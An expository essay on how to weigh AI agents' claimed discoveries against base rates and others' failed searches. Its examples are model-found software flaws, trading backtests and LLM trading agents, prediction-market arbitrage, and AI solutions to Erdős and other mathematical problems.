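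These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. The four best models each found about 60 flaws in four runs, so if the 68% holds for them, one run found about 41. Four independent runs at that rate would have found about 85. The four actual runs were therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones, which makes ρ about 0.4. One run from each of the four models found 68 flaws on average, which is worth about 2.2 independent runs. Changing models helped less than one might expect, partly because some flaws were hard for all of them. Forty runs by ten models missed 11 flaws. But even after Simecek and colleagues allowed for each flaw's difficulty and each model's strength, repeated runs agreed more than independent ones would have.

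Programs written by AI seem to share weaknesses too. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which three versions of a program, all written by language models, gave only 43% of the benefit that three independent versions would have.

A model's good ideas are shared as well as its blind spots. Let p be the probability that one run of the model on a given question produces a certain idea, and suppose every value of p is equally likely at first. If the agent has the idea on its first try, high values of p become more likely. The probability that m other runs on the same question all missed the idea is then

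2 / ((m + 1)(m + 2))

The chance that every other run misses the idea is 1.5% for ten runs and 0.02% for 100. If ten other people have put the same question to the same model, at least one of them has almost certainly seen the idea. If it is correct and easy to check, someone has probably reported it, and if nobody has, it may have failed the check. But if an idea appears in only one run in a thousand, 100 other runs would all miss it 90% of the time. The agent's owner can tell the two cases apart by asking twenty fresh copies the question, without hints, and counting how many have the idea.

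Linux maintainers have seen the effect of this. Willison quotes Tarreau as saying that two people had never before reported the same bug to the kernel's security list, and that by April 2026 it happened every day. According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026), the kernel's documentation now generally treats bugs found with AI as public, because secrecy protects little when many people can find the same flaw with common tools.

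### Estimating what remains from overlap

When two groups have searched the same code, the overlap between their finds can replace some of the guessing. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 30 finds are 30% of the total:

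total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

The estimate is too low when both teams find the same easy flaws. In the earlier example of 500 easy flaws and 500 hard ones, two searches find about 255 flaws each, with 125 in common. This gives an estimated total of 520, which covers the easy flaws but almost none of the hard ones.

In the Windows study, Kim and colleagues counted 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the 12 components over nine months. Of those fixes, 58 also stopped a crash that the models had found. The models had also found 70 other distinct flaws that still worked, which brings their total to about 128. The estimated number of flaws is 228 × 128 / 58, or about 500, about 200 of which neither side had found. This estimate is rough because some fixes blocked a crash without repairing the flaw behind it, and because the overlap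 was much greater for severe flaws than for minor ones, which can make a combined estimate too high or too low. With more data, a separate estimate for each level of severity would be better.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next find will be new. It divides the number of things found exactly once by the total number of finds. The seven models' 110 findings that still worked came from 70 distinct flaws, of which 54 were each found by only one model. The chance that the next finding by a similar model would be new to all seven is therefore about 54/110, or 49%.

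Eleven runs of GPT-6 Sol with various analysis tools produced 324 such findings but only 125 distinct flaws. Between 58 and 107 of those flaws turned up in just one run, so the next finding would have an 18% to 33% chance of being new. Some of the drop comes from the larger number of findings, since any search turns up more repeats as it goes on.

When the Good–Turing figure is near 50%, a real find will often match nothing on record. When it is 2%, nearly all real finds repeat old ones, so a claim that matches none of them deserves more suspicion. Thousands of flaws could remain even when the figure is low, if they are so hard to find that the chance of finding any of them is small. Neither method works for a single conjecture, because there is no list of finds to compare.

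### How often do separate parties find the same flaw?

Two 2017 studies tried to measure directly how often different parties find the same software flaw. In one, Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted those that at least two parties had reported. The share was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first.

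Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation measured how often outsiders had found and published the flaws behind the private group's exploits. They went through the collection year by year, removing flaws that had become public, and found that a median of 5.76% became public in a year. For 90-day periods, the median was 0.87%. Over all 14 years, about 40% became public.

Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties who reported the same flaw to the software's maker, while Ablon and Bogart counted only matches between one private group and the public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different methods, and that fuzzing finds different flaws from those people find by reading code. Both studies missed some rediscoveries. Other secret groups may have known about the RAND flaws, and people rarely report a flaw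 once a fix is public. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder of the Heartbleed flaw, although two groups found it within days of each other in 2014.

Part of the gap may come from how RAND summarized its data. The 5.76% is a median over years, and the collection included exploits whose status was unclear. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits with a clear status and a known discovery date, Ablon and Bogart found an average life of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. They modeled the risk as constant, so that average implies that about 13.5% become public in a year, close to the rate Herr and colleagues found.

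For the image library, if outsiders have a 12.7% chance per year of finding and disclosing a flaw, ten years without a disclosure reduce the odds that it exists to 26% of their starting value. If the chance is 5.76%, the odds fall only to 55%. Both rates come from flaws that at least one party had found, so ten years without a disclosure should reduce the odds even less for a flaw that is harder to find.

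Newer studies of AI systems give a wide range:

- Of the 70 distinct, still-working flaws that the seven models found in Windows, more than one model found 16, or 23%.
- In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models had 18 attempts each at finding flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never.
- Of 40 bugs that an AI system found in Chrome's JavaScript engine from February to April 2026, *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) lists three as duplicates.
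- The best model tested by Simecek and colleagues found 68% of AISLE's flaws in four runs.

The last figure is so high partly because the models were told which files to examine. None of these studies repeats the 2017 designs, so we can't tell from them how much the yearly rate has risen. The daily duplicates on the kernel list suggest that the old rates are now much too low for flaws that common AI tools can find.

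### Counting the searchers behind one claim

An agent or a reviewer can turn this into a short procedure. The numbers below, for the function in the image library, are invented.

1. List who looked, with what tools and at what exact question. Forty people have audited the library, but only 5 to 15 of them read this function looking for this kind of error. The maintainers run a fuzzer every night, which may or may not reach the function. Between 0 and 200 other people have run the agent's own model on it.
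2. Discount each group for similarity, then add the groups. With ρ between 0.1 and 0.3, the auditors count as 2.3 to 6.3 searchers. The fuzzer counts as 0 or 1. With ρ = 0.5, the copies of the model count as 0 to 2.
3. State the result as a range, here about 2 to 9 effective searchers.
4. Put both ends of the range into the failed-search formula and see how far the answer moves.

Assuming, as before, even starting odds, a 5% false-alarm rate and an unknown d, a claim from a new kind of searcher has a 77% chance of being right at the low end and 50% at the high end. For an agent of the same kind as its predecessors, the chance falls from 63% to 15%. If the owner's rule is to send any report at least as likely to be right as wrong, the new kind of agent can send its report without more counting. The owner of the other agent should first find out whether the fuzzer reaches the function and how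 many auditors actually read it.

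## When is "someone would have found it already" a good argument?

Counting searchers can work for one function in a library, but not for the price of a large company's shares, because thousands of funds look for errors in that price and keep their methods secret. Economists instead reason from incentives that if people could easily see an error in the price and profit from it, one of them would already have done so.

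### Why share prices are hard to beat

In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains how this happens. If there are signs that a share will be worth more and the price doesn't yet reflect them, traders who notice buy the share, which raises its price until it is no longer a bargain. This requires competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

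Econlib summarizes Fama's three forms of the efficient market hypothesis. In the weak form, nobody can predict returns from past prices or trading volumes. In the semistrong form, prices also reflect all other public information, and in the strong form they reflect private information too. An agent that claims to profit from price charts denies the weak form, and one that claims to profit from the news denies the semistrong form. Neither form requires prices to be right. A share that costs $50 today may be worth $20 or $80 next year, as long as nobody can tell in advance which way the price will move on average.

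Secrecy weakens this argument less in markets than in software. When a private group finds a software flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw remains in the software. A trader who finds an underpriced share can keep quiet too, but buying it pushes the price toward its proper level.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that prices can't be perfectly efficient. If prices already contained all information, nobody could earn anything by collecting it, so nobody would, and it would never reach the prices. Some errors must remain so that people can profit from finding them. Fama (1991) acknowledged that the strict version of the efficient market hypothesis assumes information and trading cost nothing. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from Australia's central bank, gives a more practical version, in which prices reflect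 information only to the extent that it is worth the cost of collecting.

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a result from the literature, shows how much can remain. Let *c* be the cost of one search, *V* the amount of money a finder can collect, and *d* the detectability. Let *p* be the probability that the prize is still there after all the failed searches so far. Another search is worth making as long as *p* × *d* × *V* is greater than *c*. If anyone may search, and searchers know these quantities, they will continue until *p* has fallen to

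p = c / (d × V)

In the table, a search costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of finding the prize. The last column adds an agent's report with a likelihood ratio of 20, as in the first example of the image library.

| What a finder can collect | Highest probability that it is still there | Probability after the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| $100,000 | 5% | 51% |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 9% |
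| $10 million | 0.05% | 1% |

So the more money an agent claims to have found, the less likely it is to be right. The relevant amount is what the finder can collect, which may be far less than the discovery is worth to the world. In the model, if a new tool cuts the cost of a search from $1,000 to $10, the highest probability that can last falls to a hundredth of its old value, but only once people have had time to use the tool. Until then, the tool's first users can find many prizes that used to cost too much to look for.

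Even a mispricing that experts have found can last. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) attributes this to professional traders mostly investing other people's money. Suppose a fund buys a share at $90 that it correctly values at $100, and the price falls to $75 before it recovers. The fund has lost 17%. Its clients see only the loss and withdraw their money, so the fund has to sell when the share is most underpriced. Fund managers know this can happen, so they bet less on the mispricing.

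### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, retells a joke about two economists. One sees a $20 bill on the street, and the other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. The second economist is wrong on a quiet street, but a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down. The chapter opens *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book on when people can expect to do better than established institutions, and separates three properties that a market or a field can have.

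- **Efficient.** Nobody can predict which way prices will move on average. His example is the price of heavily traded shares like Microsoft's over the next few months, which he considers the best estimates our civilization makes of anything.
- **Inexploitable.** Prices may be predictably wrong, but a newcomer can't profit from the error. Suppose optimists bid up the houses in a booming town. Someone who expects a share to fall can borrow it, sell it and buy it back later for less, which is called short selling. Nobody can do this with a particular house, so houses can stay too expensive for years.
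- **Adequate.** People have already taken the cheap opportunities to get something they want, such as better health. Medicine would be adequate in this sense if there were no well-known but unused way to save ten thousand lives at ten dollars each.

Anyone can buy an underpriced house, so such houses sell quickly even in a town full of overpriced ones. An AI agent that reports a great bargain there has therefore probably missed a defect such as damp, though it may well be right if it reports that a house is overpriced.

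Yudkowsky gives the treatment of his wife's winter depression as an example of inadequacy. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp, did not cure it. He looked for studies of much stronger light, found none, and hung about 130 bulbs around their apartment, which seems to have mostly worked. One patient without a comparison is weak evidence for the treatment. But he was right not to conclude from the lack of studies that the idea had failed, because hardly anyone had a reason to test it.

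### When the argument applies outside markets

The argument is strong when a field has many able searchers, a large reward for success, and a way for whoever succeeds to collect that reward. In the model above, these conditions correspond to people being free to search, a high *d* and a high *V*. The argument can fail if any one of them is missing.

| Claim | Able searchers | Reward | Way to collect it | Strength of "someone would have found it" |
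|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's shares are too cheap | Thousands | Large | Buy them | Very strong |
| A house in a booming town is too expensive | Many | Large | None for someone who doesn't own it | Weak |
| A famous conjecture has a short proof | Thousands | Fame | Publish it | Strong for proofs by familiar methods |
| A widely used program has a serious flaw | Hundreds | Bounties, reputation or sale to attackers | Report it or sell it | Strong for flaws that common tools can find |
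| A lemma in a little-read paper is false | A few | Almost none | Journals rarely publish it | Weak |
| More lamps help people with resistant winter depression | A few | Small | No product to sell | Weak |

A claim can move from one row of the table to another when the reward changes. A flaw in an obscure program is a poor target until a bank starts using the program, so the fact that nobody found it earlier is little evidence that it is hard to find.

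When the argument from silence is weak, other people's failure to find a result doesn't count against the agent's claim, but that doesn't make the claim right. A field with poor incentives may also be hard for a newcomer to succeed in, because researchers, journals and funders compete for something other than the result the newcomer offers. For example, an agent that finds false lemmas in little-read papers may be right about nearly all of them and still find no one who wants to read its reports.

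### Should an agent simply defer to the experts?

Some writers go further and say that people who disagree with the experts should usually adopt the experts' view. Yudkowsky calls this position modesty and argues against it. He quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed following majority opinion by default because it would make most people's beliefs more accurate. *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (Lewis, 2017) defends a strong version, in which people give their own impressions hardly any weight and follow an idealized consensus of experts. Lewis argues partly that experts have already considered the arguments that impress an outsider, so an outsider who adds them again counts them twice. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people's starting beliefs differ partly through accidents of birth, and that nobody has good grounds to think those accidents made their own beliefs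 more accurate than other people's.

Someone who disagrees with several equally reliable people is probably wrong if they all err independently. Suppose each person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If two of them disagree, each is equally likely to be right, but if one disagrees with three others, the dissenter has only a 1.2% chance of being right. If the three learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer, they count as one person, and the dissenter's chance goes back to 50%. The dissenter's chance is also higher if they are more reliable than the others. Someone who is right 99% of the time has a 92% chance of being right when they disagree with one person who is right 90% of the time.

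Defenders of modesty reply that people are bad judges of whether they are better than others. Yudkowsky quotes one defender, who cites a study in which people who scored in the bottom half of a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the test-takers, while those in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%. Feeling competent was therefore only weak evidence of competence.

To judge this argument, Yudkowsky asks who would gain from correcting the supposed mistake. He believed that Japan's central bank was creating too little money, which left the economy far smaller than it could have been. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could set the policy. Critics could not profit by trading either, because share prices already reflected the policy's effects. An error could therefore last even with experts in charge. The bank changed its policy soon afterward,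 and Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3%.

This is weak evidence that his method works. He himself calls the example cherry-picked, Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, and a country's growth has many causes. He also says he was badly wrong about other unpopular claims, including one about the causes of obesity. More generally, people can invent a story about bad incentives for almost any field, and a language model can write one in seconds. Such a story deserves more trust if it also predicts which errors won't be found, as the account of short selling predicts that overpriced houses will be common and underpriced ones rare.

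How much an agent should defer to experts about a discovery depends largely on whether they have rejected the idea or merely never reported it. If three referees have read a proof and found the same gap, the agent should give their judgment a lot of weight. If nobody has published the proof, the experts may never have considered it, and the failed-search formula is the better guide. In either case, the agent's owner can count how often the agent was right in earlier disagreements with experts, without having to settle the general debate about modesty.

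### What happens to known return patterns

Finance offers a test of the argument because researchers have published hundreds of patterns that seem to predict share returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of them. Compared with their returns in the original data, investments based on these patterns earned on average 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned about 7.4% and then 4.2%.

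The 26% fall happened before the papers came out, so their readers can't have caused it. It is an upper estimate of how much of the original return came from luck and from choosing the best-looking results. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. The patterns kept more of their returns in shares that were risky or hard to trade, as Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts. Publication removed much but not all of the opportunity, although trading costs would reduce what was left.

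Some published patterns were never real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted at least 316 published patterns and argued that a new one should have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 3, not the customary 2. If all 316 had been worthless, about 14 would have passed a threshold of 2 by chance, and about one would have passed 3. But researchers also try patterns that they never publish. If they had tried 10,000 worthless ones, about 27 would have passed even the higher threshold. Nobody knows how many they have tried, so no fixed threshold can fully correct for this.

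### Choosing the best of many backtests

An agent can keep the record of failed attempts that the published literature lacks. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies and the software logs every one it backtests, or tests on past prices. Gencay judged each strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe interest rate divided by how much the returns vary. A higher ratio means more return for the risk.

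If an agent tries many worthless strategies, the best will have a high Sharpe ratio by luck alone. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by comparing the winner with the ratio expected from the best of *N* worthless strategies:

threshold = s × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios among the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

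Gencay's main experiment used GPT-4.1, the prices of 453 large US companies from 2017 to 2021, and a log of 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the shares. With *N* = 102, the bracketed part of the formula is about 2.54. Gencay reports a threshold of 1.21, which implies that *s* was about 0.48.

The next step is to see how far the winner exceeded the threshold, given five years of data. Apart from a small correction for skewed or extreme returns, the calculation is

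(1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07

A standard normal variable falls below 1.07 about 86% of the time, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.86, below the usual requirement of 0.95. The next table applies the same method to other numbers of trials, keeping *s* at 0.48.

| Strategies tried | Threshold | Deflated ratio of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 | Sharpe ratio needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
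| 1 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.58 |

The same backtest would be excellent evidence if the agent had chosen the strategy in advance, but no evidence if the strategy were the best of 10,000. The caution was justified, because the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 on data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had not seen. It made 4.7% in those four years after costs, while buying and holding all the shares made 40.8%. When Gencay repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the best strategy lost 29% in the later period.

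Gencay also ran a smaller version five times with GPT-4.1. All five runs settled on the same family of strategies and gained between 26% and 33% in the later period. They count for less than five independent confirmations because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. The shares as a whole also rose by more than any of the five strategies gained, and none of the five passed the test.

A strategy that works can still fail the test. Evidence for it grows only with the square root of time, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. An agent that trades thousands of times a day can collect enough evidence in months, while one that trades once a month may need decades.

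### Profits that came from knowing the future

Counting trials can't correct for a backtest that uses information from the future. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that used each share's next-day return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its deflated ratio was a perfect 1.00. Testing it on later data didn't reveal the problem, because the later data contained the same leak.

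Real leaks are less obvious. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule on US shares in 2026: buy after a headline about good results, and bet against the share after a headline about bad ones. With headlines matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade over 444 trades. Matching them by the minute of publication and trading at the next market opening turned this into a loss of 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. The first version traded on them at the closing price, when nobody had the news yet.

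A language model can also have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in parts of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. Its ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking, but the correlation fell to 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

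Memory of this kind can look like skill. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave the same model only a company's name and the dates around an earnings announcement. It predicted the direction of the share price 59.2% of the time for announcements before the end of its training data, and 53.3% for later ones. An agent based on Google's Gemini also saw the news. It gained 0.33% per announcement in the earlier period when it knew the company's name, but lost 0.26% in the later period.

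Other studies found the same drop. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites one, *Profit Mirage*, in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of their training data. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes StockBench, a test on Dow Jones companies from March to July 2025, after the models' training. Most agents did no better than buying and holding the shares.

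Wang's larger test removed both kinds of leak as far as possible. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies over 91 runs. Wang measured each run's alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the same exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year. The average is better evidence than any single run, because an alpha had to be about 14% a year to be detectable in one run. The 95% interval for the average barely reached above zero. The agents' share picks were no better than random picks within the same industry.

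There are exceptions, but they are hard to interpret. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test in which researchers hid the names of Chinese companies from several models. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% while the market index returned 36.9%, but another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. When several models trade for a little over two years, the best is likely to beat the index by a wide margin even if none has any skill. To judge the results fairly, we would need to know the number of models and runs, and each portfolio's exposure to the market.

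### Trading with real money

Models trading live can't already know the outcomes. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. All six lost money over 57 days. On Polymarket, another prediction market, they could choose among all the available contracts and lost far less, an average of 1.1% in a month. However, they also traded less there, and one did not trade at all.

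*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 3,505 users funded agents to trade 12 speculative digital tokens. Each exchange cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise by 4.8% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it. All the agents ran on the same model, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. An agent in that crowd may have had a sound reason to buy, but hundreds of others had the same reason and had already raised the price.

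High fees don't explain all the losses. Barton and colleagues ran a second group of agents, mostly with simulated money, on a market with much lower fees. These agents would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In one four-day comparison, they made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary human traders on the same market.

| Test | Sample and period | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
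| Gencay, strategy search | Best of 102 trials, 453 US companies, 2022–2025 | Commission, bid–ask spread, effect on prices, borrowing | +4.7%, against +40.8% for holding the shares |
| Wang, portfolios | 91 runs of six models, 56 US companies, in 2020, 2022 and 2026 | 0.05% per trade, plus effect on prices and part of the overnight price change | No significant alpha; average −2.3% a year |
| Wang, earnings | 598 announcements, in 2020, 2022 and 2026 | 0.05% per trade | No agent beat buying before every announcement |
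| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | Six models, $10,000 each, 12 January to 9 March 2026 | Actual fees and spreads | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Barton and colleagues, tokens | 3,505 accounts, 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 2.3% per exchange | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
| Barton and colleagues, mostly simulated | Several hundred agents, 8 June to 26 July 2026 | 0.055% per trade | −$217,000 in total |

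These results don't rule out an AI beating the market, because Wang tested small and mid-size models and the live trials lasted only weeks. But a more capable model doesn't automatically earn more, because competing traders can buy the same model. It has an advantage only while it can detect something they can't.

### Where real mispricings last

Prediction markets have far fewer professional traders than the stock market, and some of their errors are easy to recognize. Suppose three candidates are running in an election, and each has a contract that pays $1 if they win. If the contracts cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, buying all three costs 95 cents and guarantees a payout of $1. This is arbitrage, a trade with a guaranteed profit. The profit is 5.3%, but the buyer has to wait for the election and could have earned interest on the money in the meantime.

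*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) looked for such trades on Polymarket in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, when the site charged no trading fees. It estimated that users had made about $40 million from them, including $2 million made by one account. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied a stricter definition to the same twelve months and found only $291,424.

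The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 130 because they count different things. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases that a user made within about an hour, even if the user left out unlikely outcomes. Prices can move within an hour, and unlikely candidates sometimes win, so some of these trades were risky and may have made money by luck. Gebele and colleagues counted a trade only if the user bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought contracts and converted them within about ten seconds. An agent that reports "risk-free" profits should therefore say which definition it uses.

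Polymarket provides a direct test of whether pricing errors are rarer when traders have a way to collect the reward for finding them. It sells "yes" contracts, which pay if a candidate wins, and "no" contracts, which pay if the candidate loses. Traders can immediately convert a bundle of "no" contracts into cash and "yes" contracts, but not the reverse. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes in which a trader could have profited through the existing conversion. They found 2,098 in which an immediate profit would have required the missing one, so traders usually had to wait for the event to be decided. The errors that traders could cash in quickly were much rarer on the same platform in the same weeks, although this was not an experiment.

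Simpler errors are rarer still. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched 75 million records of buy and sell offers in 3,042 basketball markets and found only seven moments during games when a trader could make a guaranteed profit from the two sides of one contract. Gebele and colleagues checked more than 308 million messages from Polymarket for mismatches between the two sides and found 20, all of them faults in the data feed. An agent that reports this kind of gap has probably found a fault in its data.

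More competition also seems to have reduced the profits. A typical conversion on Polymarket earned about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. An agent that spends more than 8 cents on computing for each attempt will now lose money, even if every error it finds is real.

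## What became of AI claims in much-studied mathematics?

A price gap closes once traders use it, but a conjecture can stay open no matter how many people work on it. People have therefore tried and failed to solve some famous problems for a century or more, and mathematicians have learned to expect the next claimed solution to be wrong too.

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claimed solutions to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The list contains 116 claims from 1986 to 2016. Some answer yes and others no, so many had to be wrong, and experts have accepted none. If we treat every success rate as equally likely beforehand, 116 failures give the next such claim a 0.8% chance of being right. Raising that to 95% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,200. The Riemann hypothesis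 is a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and that almost all are wrong.

These base rates are for human claimants, many of them amateurs. Until the spring of 2026, the record of AI claims about open problems gave little reason to expect AI to do better.

### Solutions that were already in print

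In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. Ten successes at once were hardly credible if "unsolved" meant that experts had tried and failed, and the doubters were right. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls, GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed, and Weil's post is now deleted. Exposing the mistake required checking whether the solutions were new, since a proof can be correct without being new.

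The confusion came from the word "open". The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, and Feng and colleagues quote an explanation of its labels. Roughly, a problem is "open" if at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and found none, so possibly nobody has tried hard to solve it. A reader who assumed from Erdős's name that fifty experts had tried a problem and failed could have greatly overestimated the number.

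In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. Aletheia's verifier, which checks arguments in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians gave 200 of these a definite grade and found the other 12 ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
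|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct as intended and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and left 63, of which only 6% were new. Comparing each of these with the question Erdős had in mind would then have left 13, of which 31% were new. Only a check for earlier solutions could identify the new ones, and Feng and colleagues found this the hardest part of the work. They at one time counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five, and then to four in a later version of the paper, each time because someone found an earlier solution rather than an error in the mathematics.

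Misread questions caused nearly as much trouble. Most of the 50 misreadings came from ambiguous definitions, since nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site uses. Some came from errors in the source. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a nontrivial question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated it. Mathematicians also disagreed about whether Aletheia's first proof of problem 1051 was correct. Four of five accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step by appealing to "standard" theorems. They never resolved the disagreement, so the team published a proof from another run.

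Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of them, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another is a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have settled every problem, except possibly problem 1051. They also think it plausible that people had found the four "new" solutions years before but had not considered them worth publishing.

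The agent succeeded where few people had looked, and what it found was often already known. A reader who treated people's earlier failures as evidence would have expected this.

### Ten lemmas with secret proofs

First Proof, a test designed by 11 mathematicians, removed most of these complications. In February 2026 they published ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones, from papers they had written but not yet released. Every lemma had a proof that nobody could look up. A couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them, but there were few failed attempts that would give reason to doubt an answer. The chance that an answer was right depended mostly on how often the AI found proofs and how often it produced convincing wrong ones.

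*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal model seemed to solve five problems and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's solutions. Together they solved as many as eight, at least in part. The best public models had solved two in the organizers' own tests, and outsiders who linked several models together added only one more.

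The companies could not always tell which of their proofs were right. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but judged it incorrect after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff had also suggested strategies to the model and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts, so a person had already looked at the answers. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs. A model might cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make its one crucial mistake in a tedious calculation where it is hard to find.

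For the second batch of ten problems, the organizers tested only systems they could examine, and paid experts to grade the answers. A proof passed if a journal would have accepted it with minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro scored four or five out of ten. The best score, six or seven, went to a system that let the same model consult other companies' models when it got stuck. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in fees.

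In the case of one correct answer, the mathematicians who posed the problem had already seen the strategy that the AI used but had found it too tedious to carry out. When an expert gives up on a method because it would take months, that failure is poor evidence about whether a searcher that can do the same work overnight will find a proof.

### Famous problems begin to fall

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Eighty years of searching and the embarrassment of the previous October were both reasons to doubt the announcement, but the disproof held up. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* soon listed five papers by other mathematicians that followed from it, including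 a disproof of another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

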